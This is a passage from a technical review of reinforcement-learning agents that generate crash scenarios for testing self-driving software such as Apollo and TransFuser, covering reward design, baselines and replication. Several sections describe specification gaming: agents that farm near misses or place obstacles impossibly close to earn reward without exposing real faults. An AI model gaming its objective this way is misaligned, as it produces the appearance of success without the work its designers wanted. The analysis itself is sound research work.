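The formula does not cover a TTC of exactly zero and has no separate bonus for a crash, so the reward for a crash depends on the last TTC measured before impact. DeepQTest records a scene every half second. If it measures TTC at the same rate and the car closes in at a steady speed, the last reading could be anything up to 0.5 seconds, and the reward could be 2.64 or more. The rewards for two identical crashes could therefore be quite different, depending on when TTC was last measured.

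The second reward has the same form but uses the distance to obstacles (DTO), with a threshold of 10 metres. Measuring distance requires no prediction, but it ignores how the vehicles are moving. A vehicle driving two metres to the side of the car at the same speed earns the agent 1.61, although the two could continue like this for kilometres. Under the TTC reward, the same situation earns −1 if no other obstacle is on a collision course with the car, because the two vehicles' paths never meet.

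The agent can earn a DTO reward just by placing a vehicle near the car. DeepQTest's rules allow it to add a sedan eight metres away, for a reward of 0.22, compared with −1 on an empty road. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a safe distance depends on speed and acceleration, but they use a fixed value of 10 metres. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers that distance in 0.83 seconds.

The third reward uses the highest jerk J in the three seconds. Its threshold is 5 m/s³, because normal driving stayed below that level in a preliminary study. At or above the threshold, the reward is

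R = exp [ n(J) / n(5) ] − 1

and below it, the reward is −1. With a minimum of 0, a jerk of 5 gives 1.72, 10 gives 6.39 and 15 gives 19.09. Jerk measures passengers' discomfort and is only indirectly related to collisions. A car that brakes sharply for a pedestrian produces a lot of it, and braking sharply may be exactly the right response.

### When near misses are worth more than a crash

With the TTC formula, it is possible to work out whether DeepQTest's reward rises steeply enough to make a crash worth more than a series of near misses. As an illustration, suppose the agent can arrange ten near misses in a row, each with a smallest TTC of 3.5 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, they return

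0.69 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 6.6

An immediate crash with a last measured TTC of 0.07 seconds returns 4.6 and ends the run. The ten near misses return more, and seven would have been enough to exceed the crash. This result depends on the assumed discount factor. At 0.9, the ten near misses return 4.5, slightly less than the crash.

An agent that maximises this return still gains more return by eventually crashing the car. Ten near misses followed by the crash return about 10.8, more than either alone. The agent therefore learns to delay the crash, which uses more simulation time and means that in some runs the car reaches its destination first.

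The agent can earn rewards even when the car drives well. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian who is standing still, and stops two metres short. TTC falls to about 0.8 seconds as it brakes, which earns a reward of up to 2.1 if the program measures it at the right moment. Three such stops in consecutive steps earn more than the crash.

The penalty of −1, by contrast, encourages crashes. An agent that cannot keep the car in danger loses a point at every quiet step, and a crash ends these losses. Ten quiet steps add up to a penalty of 9.6 at a discount factor of 0.99. In the DeepQTest experiments, the agents trained on TTC crashed the car in 80% of runs, on average 10.6 seconds into the drive. This is only enough time for three or four actions, so these agents evidently did not learn to collect near misses.

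*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how many kilometres per collision are in effect acceptable under published rewards for cars that learn to drive. Under one of them, a collision every 110 metres is acceptable. A tester could use the same method to calculate how many near misses are worth as much as a crash.

In the example above, the answer was about seven. Under Cho and Behl's reward, a near miss with a TTC of 3.5 seconds earns 0.29, and even an endless series of them returns only 29 at a discount factor of 0.99, far less than the 100 for a crash. The 100 may have been a guess, but it is large enough to prevent this problem except at very short TTCs. Behzadan and Munir's adversary gains nothing from near misses, since it loses points at every step without a collision. If it cannot reach its target, however, its best option is to end the run early in some other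 way.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a dense reward without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. For a tester, Φ could be a score for how much danger the car is in. For each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

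F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore gains reward when the danger rises and loses it when the danger falls. In the discounted sum over a run, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change that amount, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return equally and the ranking of policies stays the same.

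In the earlier example of ten near misses, the potential is 0.69 at a TTC of 3.5 seconds and 0 when the car is safe. The agent receives 0.686 for entering the dangerous state, loses 0.007 for each further step there, and loses 0.69 when the car returns to safety. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero. The agent therefore gets immediate feedback when it creates danger, but no net reward from near misses.

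Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. This form is therefore the only one guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the transition probabilities are unknown, as they are for Apollo.

The potential must be 0 at the end of a run, even one that ends in a crash, so the agent loses its accumulated potential at the moment of impact. With DeepQTest's logarithm as the potential, a last TTC of 0.07 seconds would subtract 4.6 from the final step's reward. If the crash earns only 1, that reward is −3.6. The best policy stays the same, but swings this large could make learning unstable, so a potential with an upper limit would be safer.

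None of the dense rewards described above has this form. DeepQTest rewards the level of danger at each step, whereas shaping would reward the change in danger, and it has no plain crash reward for shaping to preserve. Shaping would also preserve the faults of a plain crash reward. If the surest way to earn that reward is to make a truck appear beside the car, shaping would not change that.

### How the three DeepQTest rewards compared

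Lu and colleagues ran each of their twelve trained agents 20 times on each of four roads, or 80 runs per agent and 320 per reward. They compared pairs of agents using the Vargha–Delaney effect size Â₁₂, which is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the first agent has a higher value than a randomly chosen run of the second, with ties counted as half. An Â₁₂ of 0.5 means no difference, and they call a difference large if Â₁₂ is at least 0.714 or at most 0.286.

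A DeepQTest run has at most one crash, so Â₁₂ for the number of crashes is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two crash rates. Lu and colleagues report the number of crashes for the TTC agents, and the effect sizes make it possible to calculate the rest:

| Weather | Crashes in 80 runs, TTC reward | DTO reward | Jerk reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 62 | 58 | 52 |
| Rainy night | 61 | 65 | 45 |
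| Sunny day | 67 | 63 | 50 |
| Sunny night | 66 | 63 | 50 |
| All | 256 | 249 | 197 |

The difference between TTC and DTO is not statistically significant in any weather. The jerk agents caused fewer crashes than both and took longer to cause them. The difference in the number of crashes is significant in every condition except the rainy day. Its largest effect size is 0.625, which looks modest but corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points.

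Lu and colleagues recommend the TTC reward overall. Agents trained with it were best at producing low TTCs, with effect sizes between 0.185 and 0.371 against the other two rewards (lower is better). But agents trained with the DTO reward were just as clearly best at getting close to obstacles. This is unsurprising, since each agent did well on the measure it was trained on. On crashes alone, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either of these two rewards to the other.

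The TTC agents outperformed the jerk agents even on jerk, producing more of it in all four conditions, significantly in three, with effect sizes from 0.581 to 0.650. Lu and colleagues compared individual runs to find out why. In one run of a jerk agent, the jerk at successive steps was 2.44, 3.82, 6.12 and 10.42 m/s³. In a run of a TTC agent, it was 4.64, 8.58 and 8.02 m/s³. Their explanation is that the jerk agent builds up high jerk over a longer period, while the TTC agent causes a crash sooner.

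The choice of measure probably contributes. The evaluation averages jerk over all the steps of a run, so slow early steps lower an agent's score. The two runs here average 5.7 and 7.1. The jerk agent instead maximises a sum of exponentials, which depends mostly on the highest peaks. Under that reward, with a minimum of 0 and no discount, the two runs score almost the same, 7.4 and 7.5. Two selected runs are too few to confirm this explanation, and Lu and colleagues also suspect that the jerk reward trains a less stable agent. Because only one agent was trained for each reward and weather condition, chance may also have contributed, although it is unlikely to explain a shortfall in crashes that appeared in all four conditions.

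The jerk agents did produce more variety. On a score for how much the scenarios in a run differ from one another, the TTC agents had effect sizes of only 0.338 to 0.386 against them. Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. As printed, the formula adds up the differences between all pairs of scenarios and divides by the number of scenarios. Dividing by the number of pairs would give an average. With the same average difference, a run with 41 scenarios would score four times as high as one with 11, and the jerk agents' runs lasted longer because they crashed the car later or not at all. A second score, the share of configuration requests in a run that were not repeats, does not favour long runs. The jerk agents scored higher on that too, though not significantly on the rainy day, so the greater variety is probably real but smaller than the first score suggests.

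Lu and colleagues did not train an agent on the plain reward of 1 for a crash, so their experiment does not show whether the dense rewards were needed. Judging by the effect sizes, even random configuration crashed the car in a little under a quarter of runs. The first 6,000 steps of training would then have included dozens of crashes, and an agent with the plain reward might have learned well enough from them.

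## Whether the trained agent beats random configuration

Researchers use random configuration as a baseline that a trained agent has to beat, because it needs no reward, neural network or training. If an agent crashed the car in 80% of runs but random changes crashed it almost as often, the agent would not be worth the effort of training.

Comparing a trained agent with random configuration is fair only if both have the same configuration actions, the same budget and the same rule for counting crashes. A tester that can place a truck beside the car will cause crashes however it chooses its actions. Testers also cause more crashes when they have more simulation time, and it is debatable whether a learning agent's training time counts toward its budget. The counting rule alone can determine the result, as it did in the left-turn scenario, where a random tester scored 9.2 collisions under one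 rule and 0 under another.

Each tester also needs many runs. In the DeepQTest experiments, Lu and colleagues tested random configuration in three batches. Their effect sizes imply that, on the same road and in the same weather, random configuration crashed the car in 4 of 20 runs in one batch and in 9 of 20 in each of the other two.

For example, the Vargha–Delaney effect size is 0.8 if the agent causes a crash in 16 of 20 runs and the baseline in 4 of 20, and 0.5 if they do equally well.

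### DeepCollision against random and greedy testers

Lu and colleagues trained four DeepCollision models and compared them with a random tester and a greedy one on four roads on the San Francisco map. The greedy tester takes whichever action brings the highest immediate reward, much like a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0. DeepCollision was significantly more effective than both baselines at generating collisions, and its advantage over the greedy tester suggests that planning several changes ahead is worthwhile.

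"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The advantage could still be small, and the additional crashes may not have exposed faults in Apollo. Some of DeepCollision's actions can cause crashes that no driver could avoid, and an agent can beat a random tester by choosing those actions more often.

Later runs of DeepCollision do not show whether it beats random configuration. When Lu and colleagues reran it for the DeepQTest study, it produced 42 collision scenarios in twenty runs on one road and 96 on another. The random tester in that study used DeepQTest's actions, which exclude many of the changes DeepCollision can make, so the tester's crash count is not a valid baseline for DeepCollision.

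Based on the DeepCollision experiment, Lu and colleagues also recommend different intervals between actions for different road structures. This makes sense, because a car turning at a junction passes through several situations in a few seconds, while on a straight road little changes unless the agent changes it. But if a tester tries several intervals and keeps the best one for each road, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. New runs with the chosen intervals would show how much of the improvement is real.

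The DeepQTest study used one recommended model, M6, on all four roads instead of following the advice for each road. The name M6 probably refers to a six-second interval.

### DeepQTest's larger experiment

DeepQTest's evaluation is easier to assess. Lu and colleagues ran the trained agents, a random tester and a greedy tester twenty times each for every combination of four roads, four weather conditions and three rewards, for a total of 2,880 runs. The random tester chose from the same 142 actions as the agents.

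The effect sizes for the number of collisions ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, all in the agents' favour and all statistically significant. As in the comparison of the three rewards, they can be converted into crash counts:

| Reward | Trained agents, crashes in 320 runs | Random tester | Greedy tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 256 | 74 | 42 |
| DTO | 249 | 59 | 56 |
| Jerk | 197 | 62 | 63 |

The reward doesn't affect a random tester, so its three batches of runs can be pooled. The random tester crashed the car in 195 of 960 runs, or about 20%, compared with 80% for the agents trained on time to collision (TTC). The trained agents' advantage was significant in 44 of the 48 combinations of reward, road and weather. On one road on the sunny day, the TTC agent crashed the car in 17 of 20 runs and the random tester in none.

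Three of the four exceptions involved the jerk agents, and three occurred on the same road. With twenty runs per combination, the experiment could easily miss a moderate advantage. In one exception, the agent trained on distance crashed the car in three more runs than the random tester, a difference too small to rule out chance.

### A greedy tester that did worse than random

Under the TTC reward, the greedy tester crashed the car in only 13% of runs, fewer than the random tester. This is strange because the greedy tester tries every action and restores the simulation before choosing one, so it should usually find any single action that could make the car crash within three seconds.

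Lu and colleagues' published pseudocode suggests one reason. The program starts with a best reward of 0 and replaces it only when an action earns more. An action that doesn't put the car in danger earns −1, so if none of them does, the greedy tester defaults to the first action in the list. On a quiet stretch of road, it may therefore keep repeating the same request, while a random tester keeps adding different obstacles.

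When a trial ends in a crash, the program also ignores the crash signal, restores the simulation and continues. Only a crash during the chosen action ends the run, so the greedy tester may have caused many crashes in trials that the experiment never counted. If restoring the simulation did not fully restore Apollo's internal state, an action that worked in a trial could also fail when the tester repeated it.

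Trying 142 actions for three seconds each takes about seven minutes of simulated driving per decision, so the greedy tester used much more simulation than the other testers and still did worse. Its poor result is probably due more to this implementation than to any general need to plan ahead, and the random tester is the more informative baseline.

### Counting the time spent on training

The crash counts don't account for training time, which was about 33 hours of simulated driving per agent. A random tester could have used those hours to look for crashes.

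Judging by the number of scenarios recorded, the TTC agents' runs lasted about 19 seconds on average. At a crash rate of 80%, they caused one crash every 24 seconds. Most random runs do not end in an early crash, so they might last 50 seconds on average. With a crash in every fifth run, the random tester would then need 250 seconds per crash and would cause 480 crashes in 33 hours. A newly trained agent starting from zero crashes would catch up after about three and a half hours of testing.

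This estimate leaves out the time needed to set up each run and any crashes the agent caused during training. It suggests that training is worthwhile if the tester wants many hundreds of crashes from the same driving system. Training would not be worthwhile for a two-hour check of each new version if the agent had to be retrained every time. By the time the agent caught up with random configuration, both methods would have produced more than 500 crashes, and engineers would probably care more about how many different faults these revealed than about another hundred crashes.

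### MORLOT's apparent victory

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) reported an even clearer success with a simpler learning method, tabular Q-learning, which their MORLOT approach combines with many-objective search. They tested TransFuser in the CARLA simulator on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn.

MORLOT searches for ways to make the car break as many of six requirements as possible. The car must stay in its lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid a pedestrian, avoid fixed objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time and obey the traffic lights. MORLOT uses many-objective search, which pursues several goals at once and keeps a list of those not yet achieved. It has a Q-table for each requirement. At every step, it selects the requirement that earned the highest reward at the previous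 step, among those the car has not yet broken, and chooses an action from that requirement's table.

Most of the agent's 17 actions make very small changes, such as raising the throttle of the vehicle in front by 0.1 or making the fog slightly thicker. For the distance-based requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 when a violation occurs.

Ul Haq and colleagues gave each tester four hours per run and repeated the runs ten times. This budget included the time the agent spent learning, unlike the budget in DeepQTest's evaluation. They measured the share of the six requirements that the car broke at least once. MORLOT's effect sizes over random search were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94 on the three roads. On the left turn, this means that almost any run of MORLOT did better than almost any run of random search.

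Collisions with the vehicle in front accounted for much of the gap. MORLOT caused at least one in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. Random search caused none in thirty runs, and two established search methods, MOSA and FITEST, also caused none. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could steer the vehicle in front effectively enough to produce these crashes.

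### The same counting rule for both testers

Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and found another explanation in the code. A setting called "RL", which the instructions did not originally mention, determined how the program detected collisions. At the default value, the program counted a collision for the random tester only when the computed distance between the vehicles fell to zero, not when the sensors registered one. Sensor readings did count for MORLOT, because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor reported a collision.

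They ran the random tester under both rules and MORLOT as designed, with twenty repetitions of four hours on each road. The average numbers of violations of all six requirements per run were:

| Road | MORLOT | Random tester, sensors counted | Random tester, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

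Giamattei and colleagues reproduced MORLOT's original advantage over the random tester with distance alone, but it disappeared once the sensor readings counted for both testers. Each then broke between two and four of the six requirements per run, with no significant difference on any road, and MORLOT was no faster. The averages are so close that any real advantage must be small, although a non-significant result does not prove that the two methods are equal.

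MOSA and FITEST also scored zero in all their runs, which suggests that the counting problem behind random search's zero affected them too. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun those two methods. Random search's zero had been easy to accept because a learning agent ought to steer a vehicle better than a random one.

### Why MORLOT learned so little

Counting results the same way for MORLOT and random configuration explains why MORLOT's advantage vanished, but not why hours of learning brought no benefit. Giamattei and colleagues traced the lack of benefit to MORLOT's Q-table and rewards.

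MORLOT adds a row to its table whenever it encounters a new state, and the number of rows grew almost as fast as the number of actions taken. The agent therefore rarely returned to a state and corrected its old estimate. It has no experience of a new state, so its choice there is little better than random.

Ul Haq and colleagues describe ways to limit the number of states, such as rounding speeds and dividing the road into a grid. According to Giamattei and colleagues, however, the code joined the 19 measurements into a single string without grouping their values. Even with the rounding described in the original study, the table would have been huge, since weather, fog and lighting alone have more than 100,000 combinations.

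The rewards were also misleading. The reward for failing to reach the destination was highest at the start of the run and fell as the car drove, almost regardless of what the agent did. The reward for a traffic violation was zero until one occurred, and violations were rare.

The reward for approaching fixed objects was the most harmful. TransFuser never hit a fixed object in any run, but it often drove close to one, which earned the agent an average reward of 6.8. Only the rewards for approaching the other vehicle and the pedestrian averaged higher. After MORLOT had caused those easier crashes, it removed the corresponding requirements from its list and spent most of the remaining time trying to make the car hit a traffic sign.

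This resembles the problem with DeepQTest's near misses, where an agent may collect rewards for danger without causing a crash. In MORLOT, it also led the agent to spend the most time on a requirement that was nearly impossible to break, because the car kept coming moderately close to breaking it.

### A deep Q-learning agent that did beat random

Giamattei and colleagues then built a new agent to remove these causes. They replaced the table with a neural network and gave the agent a single goal, to make TransFuser collide with the vehicle in front. A run now ended at a collision or when the car overtook that vehicle. They compared this deep Q-learning agent with a random tester and a tabular Q-learning agent that had the same goal, again with twenty repetitions of four hours on each road.

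The deep Q-learning agent caused about twice as many collisions as the random tester on the straight road and the right turn, and both differences were significant. On the straight road, it caused its first collision an hour earlier on average and needed less than half of the four-hour budget to match the random tester's final total. For the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, it did no better than the random tester. Its advantage is therefore more impressive than it would be if training time were excluded, because it had to make up for this slow start within the four hours.

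The tabular agent remained indistinguishable from random configuration on all three roads, so simplifying the goal was not enough by itself. With a single goal, replacing the table with a neural network allowed the agent to beat random configuration. The experiment did not include a deep Q-learning agent with all six rewards, so it is unclear whether the network would have been enough without the simpler goal.

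On the left turn, the deep Q-learning agent caused significantly fewer collisions than the random tester. It learned to reduce the average distance between the two vehicles over the four hours, as the reward encouraged, but the number of collisions stayed low.

The layout of the road explains much of this. An obstacle stands at the start of the curve, directly ahead of the vehicle the agent controls. Only 4 of the 17 actions affect that vehicle's throttle or steering, and random choices often cancel each other out, so the vehicle mostly drove straight ahead under the random tester and hit the obstacle. Its back then stuck out into TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser ran into it. The deep Q-learning agent steered the vehicle closer to TransFuser's car and so missed the obstacle.

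On the other two roads, steering towards the car also made the vehicle hit obstacles at the roadside, where it blocked part of the lane. The tactic worked there, after failing on the left turn, because the obstacles were in different places.

The crash bonus should have prevented this, since the reward for being close was at most 100 at any step and the bonus was 1,000,000. But the agent acts at every step of the simulation, and discounting shrinks a distant reward very quickly. With MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, a crash 100 steps away is worth

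1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 27

Keeping the vehicles close enough to earn 12 at every step, roughly MORLOT's average for this requirement, yields a discounted total of about 120. If the new agent used a similar discount factor, even this enormous bonus would have had little influence until a crash was near. The agent also learns nothing from a bonus until it has caused some crashes, and on the left turn its steering made crashes rare.

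Giamattei and colleagues propose several changes. The agent could observe where the vehicles are relative to each other instead of their map coordinates, so that it recognises the same situation elsewhere on the road. It could wait for several simulation steps after each action, as DeepCollision does. It could also choose whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change, and leave the steering to a lower-level controller. They suggest that DeepCollision's collision probability could replace distance in the reward, because it also takes speed into account.

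On two of the three roads, the deep Q-learning agent caused more collisions, and sooner, than the random tester, but it did not find more kinds of failure. On all three roads, the crashes happened when the vehicle in front stopped and partly blocked the lane, which TransFuser could not handle. The random tester found this weakness too.

### What this implies for DeepCollision and DeepQTest

Giamattei and colleagues did not test DeepCollision or DeepQTest, so their result does not refute either one. Both tools use a neural network and a single reward, wait several seconds between actions, and take larger actions than MORLOT, since one request can send a pedestrian across the road. They therefore avoid most of the faults that stopped MORLOT from learning. However, DeepCollision shares one of MORLOT's weaknesses because it also describes the car's position by map coordinates.

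A counting error like MORLOT's is still possible in principle, but it would explain DeepQTest's result only if the random tester had crashed the car about four times as often as the study recorded. Errors of this size do occur, as in the left-turn figures for MORLOT's random baseline. However, DeepQTest's agents also did better on measures that do not count crashes. A run of a TTC agent had a higher, and therefore safer, average time to collision than a random run only about 9% of the time.

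That measure depends partly on the crash count, because a crash ends the run and removes the quieter driving that would have followed. But a counting error alone is unlikely to have produced such a consistent pattern. Lu and colleagues have published their code and raw results, so others can check the counting rule without getting the abandoned simulator to work. Giamattei and colleagues found MORLOT's problem by inspecting its code.

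DeepQTest's advantage is less certain outside its own experiment. The study used one driving system, one simulator and roads from one map, and the agents trained on that same map. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that generalising would require testing more driving systems and simulators, which they say would have taken too much computation. The CARLA results suggest that this limitation matters, because the same learning method caused twice as many collisions as random configuration on one road and fewer than random on another, with nothing else changed.

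The driving systems are also old. Apollo 5.0 dates from 2019, and the version of TransFuser in both CARLA studies dates from 2021. With a better driving system, learning could be more useful because random changes would seldom cause a crash, but it could also be harder because the agent would have fewer crashes to learn from. The experiments on Apollo and TransFuser don't show which effect would be stronger.

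The evidence for DeepCollision and DeepQTest also comes from overlapping teams, who wrote both the agents and the baselines used for comparison. This is normal for a new method, but MORLOT shows why outside checks matter. Its developers had published their code and repeated their runs, yet a single setting produced most of the advantage they reported. In 2024, Giamattei and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously done a replication study in this area.

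### One combined reward or several separate ones

Giamattei and colleagues reduced MORLOT's six goals to one, which left open whether a better agent could pursue several at once. Testers have good reason to want this, because requirements can conflict. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow that might be an obstacle will avoid collisions but arrive late and jolt its passengers, and a tester that looks only for collisions will miss this fault.

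Lu and colleagues had suggested extending DeepQTest in this direction. In their runs, a shorter time to collision tended to go with a shorter distance to obstacles (rank correlation 0.42) and with higher jerk (−0.25). These relationships were moderate or weak, so an agent that maximises one kind of danger will not necessarily produce much of the others.

The simplest solution, called single-objective reinforcement learning, is to add the rewards together, perhaps with different weights, and train an ordinary agent on the total. But a high reward for one goal can then make up for failure on another, and the tester has to choose the weights in advance. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate, so the agent can learn how its actions affect each goal and look for different compromises between them.

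Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2026) compared the two approaches in *Reinforcement Learning For Testing Interdependent Requirements In Autonomous Vehicles*. Lu also led the work on DeepCollision and DeepQTest. They tested an end-to-end driving controller, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, in a high-fidelity simulator. They tried to generate scenarios in which the car broke several interdependent requirements at once.

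The two approaches were about equally effective in many cases and differed mainly in how the violations occurred. This suggests that MORLOT's trouble came from its particular rewards and how it switched between them, rather than from having several goals. The simpler combined reward may be enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the car can break two requirements together, but a tester who wants to see different ways this can happen has more reason to try both approaches. Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of learning agent with each other, so similar results do not show that either would beat a random tester.

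## How the search reaches unrealistic configurations, and constraints that stop it

Crash counts can show that an agent outperforms random configuration, but they may include crashes that could not happen on a real road. When Lu and colleagues reran DeepCollision on four roads, 271 of its 307 collision scenarios broke at least one of the researchers' realism rules. How the agent is rewarded helps explain this.

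### Why impossible changes pay

DeepCollision's agent earns more the closer the car is to a crash. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, present a similar agent called AVASTRA, which also tests Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They calculate collision probability in much the same way as DeepCollision, and they print the formula. For an obstacle in the car's own lane, it is

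(safety distance − current distance) / safety distance

With AVASTRA's default settings, the safety distance to a stationary obstacle is the car's stopping distance when it brakes at 6 m/s², plus 5 metres. At 12 m/s, this is 17 metres. An obstacle 15 metres ahead therefore scores 0.12, and one 3 metres ahead scores 0.82.

An agent with this reward can raise the score from 0.12 to 0.82 in two ways. It can create a situation that Apollo handles badly, so that Apollo drives too close to the obstacle. If its actions allow it, it can also place an obstacle 3 metres ahead of the car. Placing the obstacle works every time, whether or not Apollo makes a mistake, and the formula has no penalty for obstacles that appear more suddenly than real ones could. A better-trained agent should therefore use this second method more often.

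Researchers call it specification gaming when a program scores highly on the objective its designers wrote without achieving what they wanted. Here, the designers wanted crashes that reveal faults in Apollo, but they rewarded closeness to a crash. Cho and Behl's agent, which learned to reverse a car into Apollo, is another example. An agent need not be cunning to do this, since trucks can appear from nowhere in its simulator and it has no information that real ones cannot.

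The problem arises only when the agent is rewarded for closeness and has an action that creates it directly. A tester can therefore address the problem by restricting the actions, as DeepQTest does, or by changing the reward.

### Four kinds of impossible change

Lu and colleagues replayed DeepCollision's unrealistic scenarios and traced most of them to four kinds of configuration:

- **Sudden change of time.** The clock jumps by hours in a single step, as when midday became eight in the evening just before the car hit a pedestrian.
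- **Sudden change of weather.** Sunshine turns to fog at once, which leaves the driving system less time to react to the vehicle in front.
- **Obstacle inside the safety distance.** A truck or pedestrian appears so close to the car that the driving system has no time to respond.
- **Obstacle overlapping the car.** A truck appears in space that the car already occupies. This happens because DeepCollision does not allow for the size of the new obstacle.

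They analysed historical weather records to set limits on how much the weather may change in an hour. Rain may change by up to 20 percentage points, cloud by 25, fog by 10 and the wetness of the road by 5. The clock may not run faster than the simulation.

The results varied widely between roads. The last column gives the share of unrealistic scenarios among those without a collision:

| Road | Collision scenarios | Unrealistic collisions | Share of collisions | Unrealistic share without a collision |
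|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 23 | 55% | 59% |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 96 | 94 | 98% | 96% |
| 4 | 147 | 145 | 99% | 97% |
| All | 307 | 271 | 88% | 70% |

Some runs contributed several collisions to these totals, but the number of runs with at least one unrealistic collision can be calculated from the published effect sizes. It was 14 of 20 on road 1, 8 of 20 on road 2, and all 20 on each of roads 3 and 4.

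Roads 3 and 4 both begin at a T-junction, where the car turns left from one four-lane road into another. Lu and colleagues found that DeepCollision often added obstacles while the car was turning or entering its new lane, which they give as a reason for the poor results. A position that would be safely to one side on a straight road can be in the path of a turning car.

The turn probably doesn't explain all of it. It takes a few seconds, while the runs on these roads lasted nearly two minutes. Almost all the scenarios without a collision were also unrealistic. The weather rules may have contributed, because they compare the current weather with the weather an hour earlier. If the fog changes sharply in the first few seconds, every later scenario in the run breaks the rule.

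A crash can therefore count as unrealistic even if the impossible change did not cause it. For example, the fog might thicken suddenly at the start of a run, and a minute later the car might hit a vehicle that had been in plain view for some time. The 271 collisions happened in scenarios that broke a rule, but breaking the rule probably did not cause all of them.

The table also only partly supports the argument about specification gaming. If impossible changes were an especially good way to cause crashes, unrealistic scenarios should have ended in a collision more often than realistic ones. They did so about six times as often on road 2 (2.5% against 0.4%), but slightly less often on road 1. Roads 3 and 4 each had only two collisions in realistic scenarios, too few for a useful comparison.

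This does not rule out gaming, since DeepCollision also rewards near misses, and the agent may have made impossible changes to produce them. A random tester with DeepCollision's actions would help settle the question, but the DeepQTest study did not include one. If its scenarios were unrealistic just as often, the problem would come mostly from the list of actions, not from training.

### What DeepQTest forbids

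DeepQTest requires a minimum distance between each new object and all the others, including the car under test. The minimum is 8 metres for a traffic cone, a pedestrian or an ordinary car, and 10 metres for a school bus or box truck. Lu and colleagues started from a published recommendation of 5 metres and raised it after a pilot study to allow for the objects' size and for uncertainty in the simulator.

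Traffic lights must change from red to green to yellow and back to red. They stay red for 24 seconds, green for 30 and yellow for 6, in line with a signal timing manual from the US Department of Transportation. The agent can damage a stretch of road, but not while the car is driving on it.

DeepQTest also sets the weather and the time of day from historical records instead of letting the agent choose them. The weather records come from OpenWeather, an online database that includes wind, temperature and pressure, but the simulator has settings only for cloud, rain, fog and wetness.

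DeepQTest's weather hardly changes during a run, although Lu and colleagues criticise earlier testers for using fixed weather. Their limits allow rain to change by 20 percentage points in an hour, which is about 0.1 points in the 19 seconds that an average run lasted under the time-to-collision (TTC) reward. Choosing plausible fixed weather for each run would give almost the same result. The important difference from DeepCollision is that the agent can no longer change the weather.

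This also means that the agent cannot discover that Apollo fails in fog unless the tester chooses foggy weather. The experiments used only heavy rain and clear skies. DeepCollision could search for such weaknesses itself, though it introduced fog in a way that could not happen in reality.

### A perfect score by construction

With the TTC reward, DeepQTest's agents caused a collision in 16 of 20 runs on average, and all of these collisions were realistic. None of the scenarios without a collision broke a rule either. DeepCollision produced 36 realistic collisions in 80 runs.

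Lu and colleagues attribute DeepQTest's 100% realism to its design. The rules that define a realistic scenario are largely the rules it was built to obey, so a single violation would have meant a bug in the program. The collision rate is more informative, because the agent might have found hardly any crashes once it could no longer make impossible changes.

DeepQTest's advantage over DeepCollision also depends on the road. On road 1, DeepCollision caused a realistic collision in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 16 or 17 for DeepQTest's agents. On road 2, it did so in 13 runs, compared with 15 to 17. Neither difference is statistically significant. The large differences are on roads 3 and 4, where DeepCollision had two realistic collisions on each and DeepQTest's agents had between 13 and 18. But DeepQTest reached its realistic collisions sooner on all four roads.

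The comparison may be unfair to DeepCollision. If one early jump in the weather makes the rest of a run unrealistic, any valid crash later in that run counts as unrealistic too. DeepQTest could not lose crashes this way. The DeepQTest team, which overlaps with DeepCollision's, also wrote the rules and classified the scenarios.

Nguyen and colleagues, a separate team, tested DeepCollision on a newer version of Apollo. They excluded crashes the car could not have avoided, such as those with an obstacle that suddenly appeared inside its safety zone. DeepCollision still averaged 7.6 and 12.6 collisions on two roads in San Francisco, and 5.4 and 10.4 on two roads in Tartu, apparently per 15 runs. Averaged over the four roads, that is about 0.6 collisions per run, compared with 0.45 realistic collisions per run in the DeepQTest study.

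These figures suggest that many of DeepCollision's crashes are usable, but they don't overturn the earlier result. Nguyen and colleagues did not exclude crashes that followed a sudden change of time or weather, and they did the judging themselves. A more convincing test would have people judge the realism of scenarios from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them.

### What the rules let through

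DeepQTest's objects still appear suddenly, but further from the car. A car moving at 12 m/s needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², even if it reacts instantly. If a traffic cone appears 8 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash, yet the scenario counts as realistic. At this rate of braking, 8 metres is enough only up to 9.8 m/s (about 35 km/h), so a safe distance would have to increase with speed.

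The spacing rule also allows scenes that are absurd as a whole. For example, the agent could add three school buses, a traffic cone and two crossing pedestrians around the car within 18 seconds, as long as they are all at least 10 metres apart, because no rule limits how many objects can appear or requires them to make sense together. An intact road can also become severely damaged just before the car reaches it, since the rule protects only the road the car is already on.

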